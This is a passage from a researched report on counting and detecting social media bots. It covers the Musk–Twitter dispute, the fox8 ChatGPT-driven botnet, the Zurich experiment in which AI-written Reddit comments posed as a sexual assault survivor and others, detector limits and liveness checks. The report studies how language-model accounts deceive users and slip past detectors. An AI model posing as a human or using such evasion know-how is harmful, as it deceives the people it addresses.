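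Different populations can therefore explain most of the gap between Musk's impression and Twitter's figure. They do not fully explain why his experts estimated the spam share of mDAU at 10% or more. That disagreement also depends on how spam is defined and on the mistakes of both Botometer and Twitter's reviewers, and outsiders could not measure the effect of any of these. Filippo Menczer, who directs the Indiana University observatory that runs Botometer and had been consulting for Twitter, told the Associated Press that precise counts were "almost impossible". He guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

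Both sides had a financial interest in the bot count. Twitter earned most of its revenue from advertising, so it wanted its users to look real. A high enough share of fake accounts might have freed Musk from a purchase that had become more expensive for him as Tesla's share price fell.

### Two court cases and no ruling on the number

The Delaware court came close to making an independent check possible. Musk's lawyers had asked for nearly three years of data on every account in mDAU, a request McCormick called "absurdly broad". On 25 August 2022 she instead ordered Twitter to hand over data on the 9,000 accounts from its last review of 2021, along with documents showing how it had selected them. Only lawyers and data scientists on an agreed list could see the data.

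Two weeks before the trial was due to start on 17 October, Musk said he would go ahead at the original price. The sale closed later that month, so the court never decided whether the share was below 5%. Ferrara had been preparing to testify for Musk, but his analysis and its supporting documents, about 350 pages, remained in confidential court filings.

Twitter's bot count returned to court when investors who had sold shares during the dispute sued Musk. In March 2026 a jury in San Francisco found that his tweets of 13 and 17 May had misled them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jurors treated a third statement, made on a podcast, as opinion and rejected the claim that he had schemed to lower the share price. When the investors' lawyer suggested during the trial that Musk was using "the wrong denominator", Musk replied that he was using "the number that people can experience".

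This case did not settle the number of bots either. In the *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge upheld the verdict on the first tweet because the deal had never been on hold. He overturned the verdict on the second, which contained the 20% figure, because the investors had not shown that it caused them a loss. He also found enough evidence for jurors to conclude that Musk had used bots as a pretext, but this finding concerns Musk's motives rather than how many bots there were.

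### What the platforms publish now

SpaceX, which now owns X, describes its user numbers in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors. It counts "supported accounts", which may be people or bots and can include fake and spam accounts if they are active. SpaceX reported more than 1.3 billion such accounts across X and its chatbot Grok in the year to March 2026, and about 550 million monthly active users. Neither measure gives the share that is fake or is comparable with mDAU.

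Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Its definition of a fake account differs from Twitter's. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, fake accounts include personal profiles for businesses and pets, so a real person who opens a profile for their dog adds to the total. Facebook's 2020 estimate of 16% was higher partly because it also included duplicate accounts.

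The number of fake accounts Meta removes is a poor guide to how many remain. Facebook removed 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, many probably within minutes of their creation. It removed 3.5 billion over the year, down from 4.33 billion in 2024, according to PPC Land. The fall could mean that fewer people tried to create fakes or that Facebook caught fewer of them.

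Changes in labelling can also look like changes on the platform. Social Media Today quotes Meta attributing a rise in its measured prevalence of harmful content largely to better reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the new system has a different recall or specificity from the human reviewers, the published share could move even if the true share stays the same. Meta also reports that its enforcement decisions are about 91% precise on Facebook, but that figure covers enforcement in general and does not measure how many fakes Meta misses.

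Public data doesn't include Meta's list of daily users or its login records, so outsiders cannot check its percentage. The Delaware case suggests that an audit would be practical, since Twitter told the court it could produce the records of its 9,000 sampled accounts in under two weeks. Auditors would need to draw the sample themselves and label the accounts without knowing the company's verdicts. They would also need to measure their own recall and specificity on accounts whose status is already known, because the Rogan–Gladen correction requires both.

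## The fox8 botnet and the Reddit persuasion experiment: accounts run by language models

Any audit of a platform's bot count depends on reviewers who can recognise a fake account. That became harder after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a new and fitting reply to every post, so an operator doesn't need a staff of writers or a stock of repeated messages. Two well-documented cases show what such accounts look like. The fox8 botnet was discovered because its operator was careless, and the Reddit persuasion experiment came to light because the people responsible admitted to it.

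### How the fox8 accounts gave themselves away

ChatGPT refuses requests that break OpenAI's rules, and in 2023 its refusals often began by identifying it as an AI language model. Bot operators who posted its output without reading it sometimes posted these refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts were probably run by people, since 76 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand seemed to belong to users who were quoting or retweeting ChatGPT.

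Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news (unrelated to the news outlet fox8.com), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. All three domains were registered within two days in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, copied their articles from established media and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers found 1,140 accounts that had linked to at least one of them and named the group the fox8 botnet.

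Other evidence suggested a single operator. On average, each account followed 13 or 14 others in the group, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary widely. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase. Many fox8 accounts displayed stolen selfies, and their profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency. Most were more than seven years old, so a detector that treats new accounts as suspicious would not have flagged them for their age.

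The researchers could not show that ChatGPT had written everything the accounts posted. They were most certain about 1,205 self-revealing tweets, of which 81% were refusals to produce harmful content and 12% were replies to requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless requests seldom produce a refusal, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that most of the botnet's tweets were hateful.

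The same bias affects the list of accounts. All 1,140 came from the 9,112 that had posted the phrase, so the list leaves out any fox8 account that never posted it, as well as every botnet with a more careful operator. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but a search for mistakes can't show how many accounts it missed.

### Existing detectors on fox8

Menczer's own tool, Botometer, had close to zero recall on the fox8 accounts at the usual threshold of 2.5. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts mixed original tweets, replies and retweets much as people do. Yang and Menczer concede that even experts cannot easily tell whether such an account is a bot by inspecting it in isolation.

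They then tried two programs meant to recognise AI-written text. GPTZero gave nearly all the tweets a probability close to zero, including the self-revealing ones. OpenAI's classifier did better on single tweets, so the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets. They tested this on fox8-23, a dataset of the 1,140 bots and 1,140 people from older research collections. The bots averaged 57.7 and the people 48.6, and a threshold of 52.7 gave an F1 of 0.84.

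The people's scores were far more spread out than the bots'. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots and wrongly flags about a third of the people. On a platform where 1% of accounts are bots of this kind, only about 3% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

In a field test on 1,986 random Twitter accounts from May 2023, the method flagged 815, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two short tweets in the period examined, and the classifier scored even "thank you" and "amen" above 60.

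Coordination was a better clue than writing style, since the accounts shared links, hashtags and followers. But the researchers knew which websites to look for only because some tweets revealed that a language model had written them, and they warn that these signals may not help detect other botnets.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts to measure whether the comments changed people's minds. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, according to Willison (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University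 researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

If there were between 24 and 60 accounts, each made roughly 30 to 70 comments over four months, or one every two to four days. Systems like SynchroTrap have little to match when a few dozen accounts each comment this rarely and in different words, which helps explain why these accounts could go unnoticed.

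According to Ho (2025), the forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" in the study. The posting had ended by then. Reddit's own systems may have removed some of the accounts earlier, but any removals had not alerted the moderators to the experiment. The moderators told the community on 26 April 2025.

The accounts are more accurately called hybrid accounts than bots, the term used in press reports, because a person approved each comment. They were also Sybil accounts, since one team ran dozens of them. The researchers could have passed any test that requires only that a living person be present. A limit of one account per person would have left them with one account for each team member.

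The dispute that followed was mostly about consent and deception. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject's importance justified the study, "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators called the study "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

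Independent researchers also condemned the experiment. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" it was unethical, though, as their title suggests, they did not want to end all experiments on platforms. The experimenters' defence has some force, because a laboratory study can't show how people react when they have no reason to suspect a machine. But it doesn't explain why one account had to pose as a survivor of sexual assault, and the people who debated with that account never had a chance to refuse to take part.

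### How well people spot AI-written accounts

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of consent because the participants know that some of the text comes from a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit post followed by two conversations of the same length, one from Reddit and one written by an LLM. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks picked the human conversation 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 66% of the time when the other conversation came from GPT-4o, but only 56% when it came from Llama 3 70B, a model that anyone can download.

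Their overall result corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.61. Longer conversations gave them no clear advantage. They did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with sixteen, perhaps because they got tired. Only the eight-comment result differed significantly from the single-comment result.

Ordinary users probably do worse than the study's participants, because nobody tells them that one of two conversations is fake and they don't get a human version for comparison. The models in the study date from 2024 and had only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users, so newer models with more detailed instructions may be harder to spot. But participants saw only text, whereas a suspicious moderator can also look at an account's profile and history.

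People may be better at spotting AI in a conversation they take part in than in one they only read. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) recorded games in which middle-school pupils tried to identify the AI players. Three language models given the transcripts afterwards did better than chance but much worse than people. Many of the set-ups hardly beat calling every player human, and some got worse as conversations grew longer. All three models were fairly small, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

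### Detectors built for these accounts

Researchers have since trained detectors specifically on accounts run by LLMs. Training data is scarce because operators don't identify their bots, and researchers who release their own risk a repeat of the Zurich affair. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated the bots in *BotSim*. They collected posts and comments by 1,907 real users of six Reddit news forums, then had GPT-4o mini play 1,000 invented users who tried to spread disinformation among them. The simulated bots posted nothing on Reddit. The resulting dataset, BotSim-24, has reliable labels because the researchers created every bot.

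Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, trained a detector on both fox8-23 and BotSim-24. One part of the detector uses GPT-2, an older language model, to turn the words in a user's profile into a vector. The other processes numbers such as follower counts, the repetitiveness of the account's sequence of posts, replies and retweets, and scores from two text detectors for how AI-like its posts are. A small neural network combines the outputs of both parts to classify the account. TRACE-Bot was 98.5% accurate on fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24.

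Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the detector gets only one kind of data:

| Data used | fox8-23 accuracy | BotSim-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Text of posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone does as well as the full system on one dataset and slightly better on the other. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that profiles are highly informative, but still argue that all three kinds of data are needed. A more worrying explanation is that the datasets contain shortcuts, like the verified badge in TwiBot-20.

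In fox8-23, all the bots come from one botnet and commonly mention cryptocurrency in their profiles, while the human accounts come from four collections made years earlier for other purposes. A detector could do well by learning to recognise cryptocurrency fans, or profiles from 2023, without learning anything about LLMs. In BotSim-24, a single model wrote the bots' usernames and profile descriptions, so these may share patterns that another operator's bots would lack. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested TRACE-Bot on accounts from the same dataset, so, as with the behaviour-change method, the results don't show how well it would find an unknown botnet.

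Qiao and colleagues point out another flaw in BotSim-24. The real users had written everything before the simulation began, so bots reply to people but people never reply to bots. BotRGCN, the graph network from the TwiBot group, reached 89.9% accuracy on this dataset, compared with about 51% for a method that used only text. Part of its success came from the missing replies, which a successful bot on a real debate forum would receive. When the researchers reversed some of the links at random to imitate people answering bots, accuracy at first fell.

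The published results for BotSim-24 are also hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues ran three versions of BotRGCN on it and got accuracies between 57% and 69%. Their table of datasets lists 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, nearly the reverse of the original numbers. A mistake only in the table would not affect the results, but if the labels themselves were swapped, the reported recall is the share of people, not bots, that the detector recognised. Wang and colleagues also write that the test set kept the dataset's original proportions, but their accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if half the test accounts were bots.

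Even at face value, the 98.5% result is less impressive than it sounds. TRACE-Bot wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the human accounts in fox8-23. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flagged accounts would be bots. TRACE-Bot's lead over the best older detector in the comparison was only about two accounts in each test set.

### AI swarms

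Bouleimen and colleagues warn that operators could use coordinated "AI swarms" to create a false consensus through realistic conversations, a danger also discussed in a 2026 article in *Science*. The fox8 accounts were a primitive version of this. They seemed to follow fixed rules about when to post, reply or retweet, and used ChatGPT only to write the text. In a more advanced swarm, each account would choose its own actions and adjust them to people's responses.

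The best available test of whether coordination detectors could find such a group is *TeleTwin*, by Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026). They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly from channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then inserted AI-written campaigns among these real messages, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to a campaign.

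Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or matching times failed once the campaigns no longer left these traces. Comparing the meaning of messages worked better and could even link messages in different languages, but it found only the loud campaigns. Its false positives were also more common for some political perspectives than for others. Some of these may not have been errors, since nobody knows whether any of the real channels were already coordinating. Real channels also often act at nearly the same time without any campaign. One in ten of their forwards came within about two minutes of the original post.

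Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which an LLM wrote the ordinary messages as well as the campaign's. Every detector failed on it because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so a campaign did not stand out. A benchmark that simulates both ordinary users and bots could therefore make detectors look much worse than they are. BotSim-24 avoids this particular problem by using real people's posts.

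### How accurate a text detector can be

Better data and larger models will improve detectors, but there is a limit that no detector can exceed. Suppose that h(x) is the probability that a person writes the text x, and m(x) the probability that a machine does. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ × Σ |m(x) − h(x)|,

summed over all possible texts. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

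TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's recall and its false positive rate:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

Recall can't exceed 1 either, so the curve of recall against the false positive rate must stay below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line gives the limit:

ROC-AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have a ROC-AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, credit this result to Sadasivan and colleagues, who concluded that detection becomes impossible as machine text gets closer to human writing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the same constraint as an error rate. If people and machines are equally common, any detector is wrong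 at least ½ × (1 − TV) of the time, which is 40% when TV is 0.2.

Detectors can't always reach this limit. Suppose that posts come in only two styles, formal and casual, and that 60% of a machine's posts are formal, compared with 40% of people's. TV is then 0.2. Flagging every formal post gives a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, and the ROC-AUC is 0.60, below the limit of 0.68.

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that nobody has to judge an account by one post. If the posts are independent, the distance between the two sources grows with every post and approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the example, one can count an account's posts and flag it if most are formal:

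| Posts per account | Accounts judged correctly | TV | Limit on ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.96 | Over 0.99 |

The more closely machine text resembles human writing, the more posts a detector needs to tell them apart. The number grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text for a single post, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of posts needed. In the researchers' experiments on news and encyclopedia text, a simple classifier's ROC-AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Evasion attempts lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts still improved it.

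The reply is correct as mathematics, and it fits social media better than it fits a single school essay. It fails if TV is exactly 0. It is also weaker for accounts that post rarely, such as those in the Zurich experiment, and for posts that depend on one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent posts and find that stronger dependence means more posts are needed. If every post only repeats information from the first, the extra posts don't help.

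The assumption that causes the most trouble in practice is that all people draw their posts from the same distribution. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist, a lawyer and someone writing in a second language all write differently. Suppose that one person in ten writes formal posts 60% of the time, as the machine does. Reading more of their posts only makes it clearer that they write like the machine. With unlimited posts, a detector could catch every bot and clear the other 90% of people, for a ROC-AUC of 0.95. But it would also flag the 10% who write like the machine, so if 1% of accounts were bots, only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

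In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Jiang and colleagues later reported near-perfect results and no bias against non-native speakers on essays from a graduate admissions test, but they used detectors built for that test. Social platforms have no standard writing task or fixed population of writers, so detectors used there are likely to perform more like those Liang tested.

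Collecting more posts can't resolve cases of mixed authorship either. In the Zurich experiment, the model wrote the comments and people approved them. A perfect text detector would have labelled those comments as AI-written, but it would have given the same label to posts from an honest user who asked a chatbot to improve their English.

The limit also applies only to the evidence the detector sees, and an account's links or login records can add to the evidence in its text. Schnell points to asking questions as another way to get more evidence, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. Turing's interrogator could choose each question in light of the previous answer, rather than having to judge a finished text. Being able to ask questions can never make the best possible test worse, and it may make it much better.

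## Digg, Reddit and X in 2026: asking suspected accounts to prove a human is present

In 2026, Reddit and X began asking accounts that looked automated to show that a person was present, for example by unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint. Digg, a smaller site, had recently shut down after failing to keep bots out.

### Digg's two-month beta

Digg users submitted links and voted on them, and links with more votes appeared higher on the page. The site opened in 2004 and once drew around 40 million visitors a month, according to Singh (2026) in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit. They launched a public beta in January 2026, and the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced its closure on 13 March.

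Mezzell wrote in Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that spammers immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a link there could raise a website's search ranking. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts using its own tools and those of outside vendors, but could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

A small share of bots can distort a ranking. Suppose 10,000 people each vote for one of 1,000 links, so the average link gets ten votes. An operator with 100 accounts can add 100 votes to a single link. Only about 1% of the voters would be bots, but their link would probably be at or near the top.

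The usual detection methods are also hard to use on a new site. Tests of SybilRank excluded very recent accounts, but on a two-month-old site every account is recent, and even real users have little history to examine.

Another reason Mezzell gave for the closure was that Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to the platforms they already used. The two problems probably made each other worse, since the same number of bots does more damage among fewer real voters. It is also more comfortable for a company to blame bots than a lack of interest in its product. The statement doesn't include a count of Digg's real users, so the number of bans isn't enough to work out what share of its accounts were bots.

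Digg returned in May as an AI news aggregator. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, it follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it selected using X's social graph. Rose didn't explain how the new site keeps bots out. Relying on well-known people makes it less important to know whether a stranger is real, but also gives strangers less say in what others see.

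### Reddit labels some bots and questions other accounts

Reddit had promised some kind of human check after the Zurich experiment. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit would need to know whether a user was human, but "we never want to know your name or who you are", according to Social Media Today. He gave the details on 25 March 2026, twelve days after Digg's closure, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)".

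Under the Reddit policy that PPC Land (2026) describes, developers who register a permitted bot get an [App] label for its account. Reddit has long removed spam and bot accounts, and still removes an average of 100,000 a day. If an account behaves like a bot but Reddit isn't sure, the account may have to show that a person is behind it, and Reddit may restrict it if it fails. Huffman said such checks would be "rare" and would not affect most users, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit's first methods for these checks were Face ID (Apple's face unlock) and passkeys (a replacement for passwords).

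The label identifies declared bots to readers and saves Reddit from having to detect them. It does little about hidden bots, because an operator who wants an account to pass as a person has no reason to register it.

The [App] label can mislead readers about accounts that mix human and automated activity. A volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive tasks could receive the label even if they write every post and comment by hand, and readers might assume software wrote them. Someone who pastes in chatbot answers all day may get no label. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "annoying" but said Reddit was currently focused on whether a real person was behind the account. Individual communities can still ban AI-written text, as r/changemyview had done before the Zurich experiment.

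Reddit is also considering outside services such as World ID, which aims to prove that each user is a different person. Huffman called government ID checks the "least preferred" option, for use only where the law requires them, and named the United Kingdom and Australia as examples.

### X removes chatbots, then adds liveness checks

X announced in July 2026 that it had removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, wrote that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, according to Montti's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026).

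The 42,000 accounts are less than 0.01% of the roughly 550 million monthly users that SpaceX reports. One user's comment welcoming the removals, that "it feels like there are millions more left", is a poor guide to the number of bots, as was Musk's impression in 2022.

In October X added liveness checks, which test whether a living person is at the device. X said it may ask for one if it flags an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the user can submit a selfie video or use Apple's Face ID or its fingerprint reader, Touch ID. X also planned to let people wave a hand in front of the camera instead.

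By 2021, Instagram was already asking some suspicious accounts for a video showing their owner's face from several angles, according to The Verge's *Instagram asks suspected bots to verify themselves with video selfies* (2021).

News coverage of X's launch gave no figures for how many accounts passed the checks or how many real users X locked out by mistake. Hutchinson cites reports that the bot problem had grown worse under Musk, and suggests that X's launch of Grok bot accounts may have contributed. Without figures from before and after October, nobody outside X can tell whether the checks have reduced the number of bots.

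### What a passkey or a selfie proves

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager holds the private key, and the platform stores the public one. To check an account, the platform sends a new random number. The user unlocks the passkey, the device signs the number with the private key, and the platform verifies the signature with the public key. The user can unlock the passkey with a face, a finger or the device's passcode, according to The Verge's *The X iPhone app added passwordless logins with passkeys*.

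The platform learns that the right key signed the number and that the device reported an unlock. It doesn't see the face or fingerprint, because biometric data "is never sent to any remote server", according to the FIDO Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes passkeys. This protects users' privacy, but the platform can't tell whether the same person unlocked twenty different accounts.

Huffman discussed these methods on the TBPN podcast on 20 March, according to Lakhani. Slashdot's *Reddit Is Weighing Identity Verification Methods To Combat Its Bot Problem* quotes him as saying that the check "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far", because someone has to touch or look at something. "Gets you pretty far" is more accurate, since a successful unlock only makes it likely that somebody acted at the device and doesn't show who.

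A selfie video gives the platform more to examine. In *Explaining liveness detection*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes active checks, in which the user performs an action such as turning their head, from passive ones, which analyse the picture for signs such as depth and the way skin scatters light. Both produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold, as with a bot detector. A liveness check alone doesn't compare the face with a stored photo, reveal the person's name or find the same face on several accounts, although a platform that kept the videos could search them for repeated faces.

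Neither method shows who writes the posts, because the check takes a few seconds and the account may go on posting for years. A paid troll with twenty accounts is a living person at every check, and so is someone who has hijacked another user's account. One person who praised X's July removals complained about accounts that "only occasionally" automate their replies. The owner of such an account can pass the check honestly, even though Bier objected to automated replies.

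Presence checks can still make large operations more expensive. If each check takes 30 seconds of somebody's time, checking 42,000 accounts once takes 350 hours, while checking 60 takes half an hour. The checks should be a greater obstacle to a big bot farm than to a small team like the one in Zurich. A Reddit moderator similarly argued for stricter rules in 2025, writing that raising the cost of bot farming would reduce the number of bot farms.

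### Combining a detector with a check

In the earlier example of a million accounts, 5% of them bots, a detector flagged 45,000 bots and 47,500 people. Suppose the platform asks all of these flagged accounts for a presence check instead of suspending them, and 98% of the people and 10% of the bots pass. A bot can pass because someone completes the check on its behalf or because of an error in the check. These rates are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

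The platform then restricts 40,500 bots and 950 people. Precision rises from 49% to 40,500 ÷ 41,450, or about 98%. But 9,500 of the 50,000 bots remain. Of these, 4,500 passed the check, and 5,000 never had to take it because the detector missed them.

The large improvement follows from Bayes' rule. A flag from the detector multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 18. Bots fail the check 90% of the time and people 2% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds by another 45 (90 ÷ 2). Even if only 1% of the accounts were bots, the platform would restrict 8,100 bots and 990 people, a precision of 89%, compared with 15% for the detector alone.

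The result depends on both pass rates, but in different ways:

| Bots that pass | People who pass | Bots restricted | People restricted | Precision | Bots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 40,500 | 950 | 98% | 9,500 |
| 50% | 98% | 22,500 | 950 | 96% | 27,500 |
| 10% | 85% | 40,500 | 7,125 | 85% | 9,500 |
| 50% | 85% | 22,500 | 7,125 | 76% | 27,500 |

If half of the flagged bots pass the check instead of a tenth, precision drops by only two points, but almost three times as many bots remain active. A platform could then truthfully report that nearly all the accounts it restricted were bots, even though more than half of its bots were still active.

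Passing the check is also weaker evidence that a person runs an account than it seems. In the first row of the table, 46,550 people and 4,500 bots pass, so about 9% of the accounts that passed are bots. That is higher than the 5% among all accounts because only suspicious accounts had to take the check. About 0.6% of the accounts that the detector never flagged are bots.

Since a wrongly flagged person can now clear their account in seconds, a platform could flag more accounts. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detector's recall from 90% to 97% and its false positive rate from 5% to 20%. With the original pass rates, only 6,350 bots would remain, and precision would still be 92%. But the platform would have to check 190,000 people instead of 47,500. Reddit can't do this because it has promised to keep checks rare. Even the original example would require checks on more than 9% of accounts,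 so Reddit presumably has to use a stricter threshold and accept that more bots will never face a check.

The 98% pass rate for people is probably optimistic, because those who never respond count as failing. Many of the party followers whom Botometer flagged hadn't posted for months or years, and such users may not see a request. Others will refuse. Several Reddit users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory, and nixCraft, an account on the social network Mastodon, responded to his post with "I am not giving you any ID", although the policy didn't ask most users for ID. If 20% of the flagged people ignore the request and 98% of the rest pass, the platform restricts 10,260 people, and precision falls to 80%. Some of those restricted may not mind, because they abandoned their accounts long ago.

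### Who gets locked out

Some people are physically unable to pass a face check. In India, acid attack survivors could not open bank accounts online because the software asked them to blink, which their injuries prevented. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, reports that the Supreme Court ordered the country's central bank on 30 April 2025 to require alternatives. The ruling concerned banks, but a social platform that asks for a particular facial movement would exclude the same people.

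Che also describes a survey by Face Equality International, which campaigns for people with facial differences. Among respondents who had used face checks in secure apps such as banking apps, 46% said the checks worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. The survey had 60 usable responses from people who chose to take part, so it can't show how often such checks fail in general, but it does show that some people run into the problem repeatedly. One Google phone owner with a small, receding jaw gave up on registering their face because the phone kept telling them to raise their chin.

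These failures may not show up in laboratory figures. One liveness product earned a certificate with a false rejection rate of 0.14%, but the certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences. If such people made up one in a thousand of those tested and the product rejected all of them, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Other tests are much less demanding. Rijo reports that iBeta, a leading test laboratory, now allows a product to reject up to 15% of genuine attempts at its first two levels and 10% at the third. The first level includes only 50 genuine attempts, so even a product that accepted all 50 could have a true rejection rate of up to about 6%.

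A real user loses access only if the detector wrongly flags them and they then fail the check, so the two error rates multiply. With a 5% chance of a wrong flag and a 2% chance of failing the check, a typical user has a 0.1% chance of losing access. For someone who passes face checks only half the time, the chance is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. People the detector flags more often, such as new users, also have to take the check more often. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. If it checked 1% of them, half of those checked were people, and 2% of those people failed, it would wrongly restrict about 12,000 people.

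Offering several methods helps people who can't or don't want to use one of them. Touch ID suits someone whose face scan fails, and a hand wave may suit someone who doesn't want to show their face, though not someone who can't raise a hand. A passkey unlocked with a passcode needs no biometric check. People without a suitable device may still have trouble. *Liveness*, a help page from Sumsub, which sells liveness checks, lists a broken camera, glasses, hats and masks among the common reasons for rejection.

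Reddit's use of reports from other users creates a further risk. The company planned to count even informal comments accusing someone of being a bot, so a hostile group could try to trigger checks on people whose views it dislikes. A passkey check would take the target a few seconds, but a biometric scan would be more intrusive, particularly for someone who posts anonymously for their own safety. Huffman's post did not describe specific safeguards against malicious reports.

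Anyone who fails the check by mistake needs a way to appeal, and an appeal that only asks for another video doesn't help someone whose face the software can't read. One Reddit user told Huffman that Instagram had wrongly flagged her as automated, that sending videos of herself had not restored her account, and that she could find no way to reach a human reviewer. This is one unconfirmed report, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar problem on Facebook and Instagram, where people who appeal against a mistaken ban often face another automated system.

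## World ID and personhood credentials: proving one person per account

Someone who passes a presence check for one account can pass it again for another. To limit each person to one account, a platform has to determine whether two accounts belong to the same person. Several proposals aim to do this without asking for names.

### Why somebody has to vouch

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with one another directly. He proved that without a trusted authority, one party can always present several identities unless everyone has nearly equal resources and all checks happen at the same time. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

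Without an authority, members can test newcomers themselves by giving each identity a task that one computer could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest computer an honest participant might use, so a machine 50 times as powerful can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, one machine can pass as any number of participants by taking the tests one after another under new names.

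Members could instead accept anyone whom, say, 100 existing members vouch for. An attacker who gets 100 false identities through the puzzles can then use them to vouch for any number of others. If 10,000 honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each of 100 groups of 100 members, and each identity will have 100 members vouching for it.

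A presence check also tests for a limited resource, human attention, but platforms don't check all accounts at the same time.

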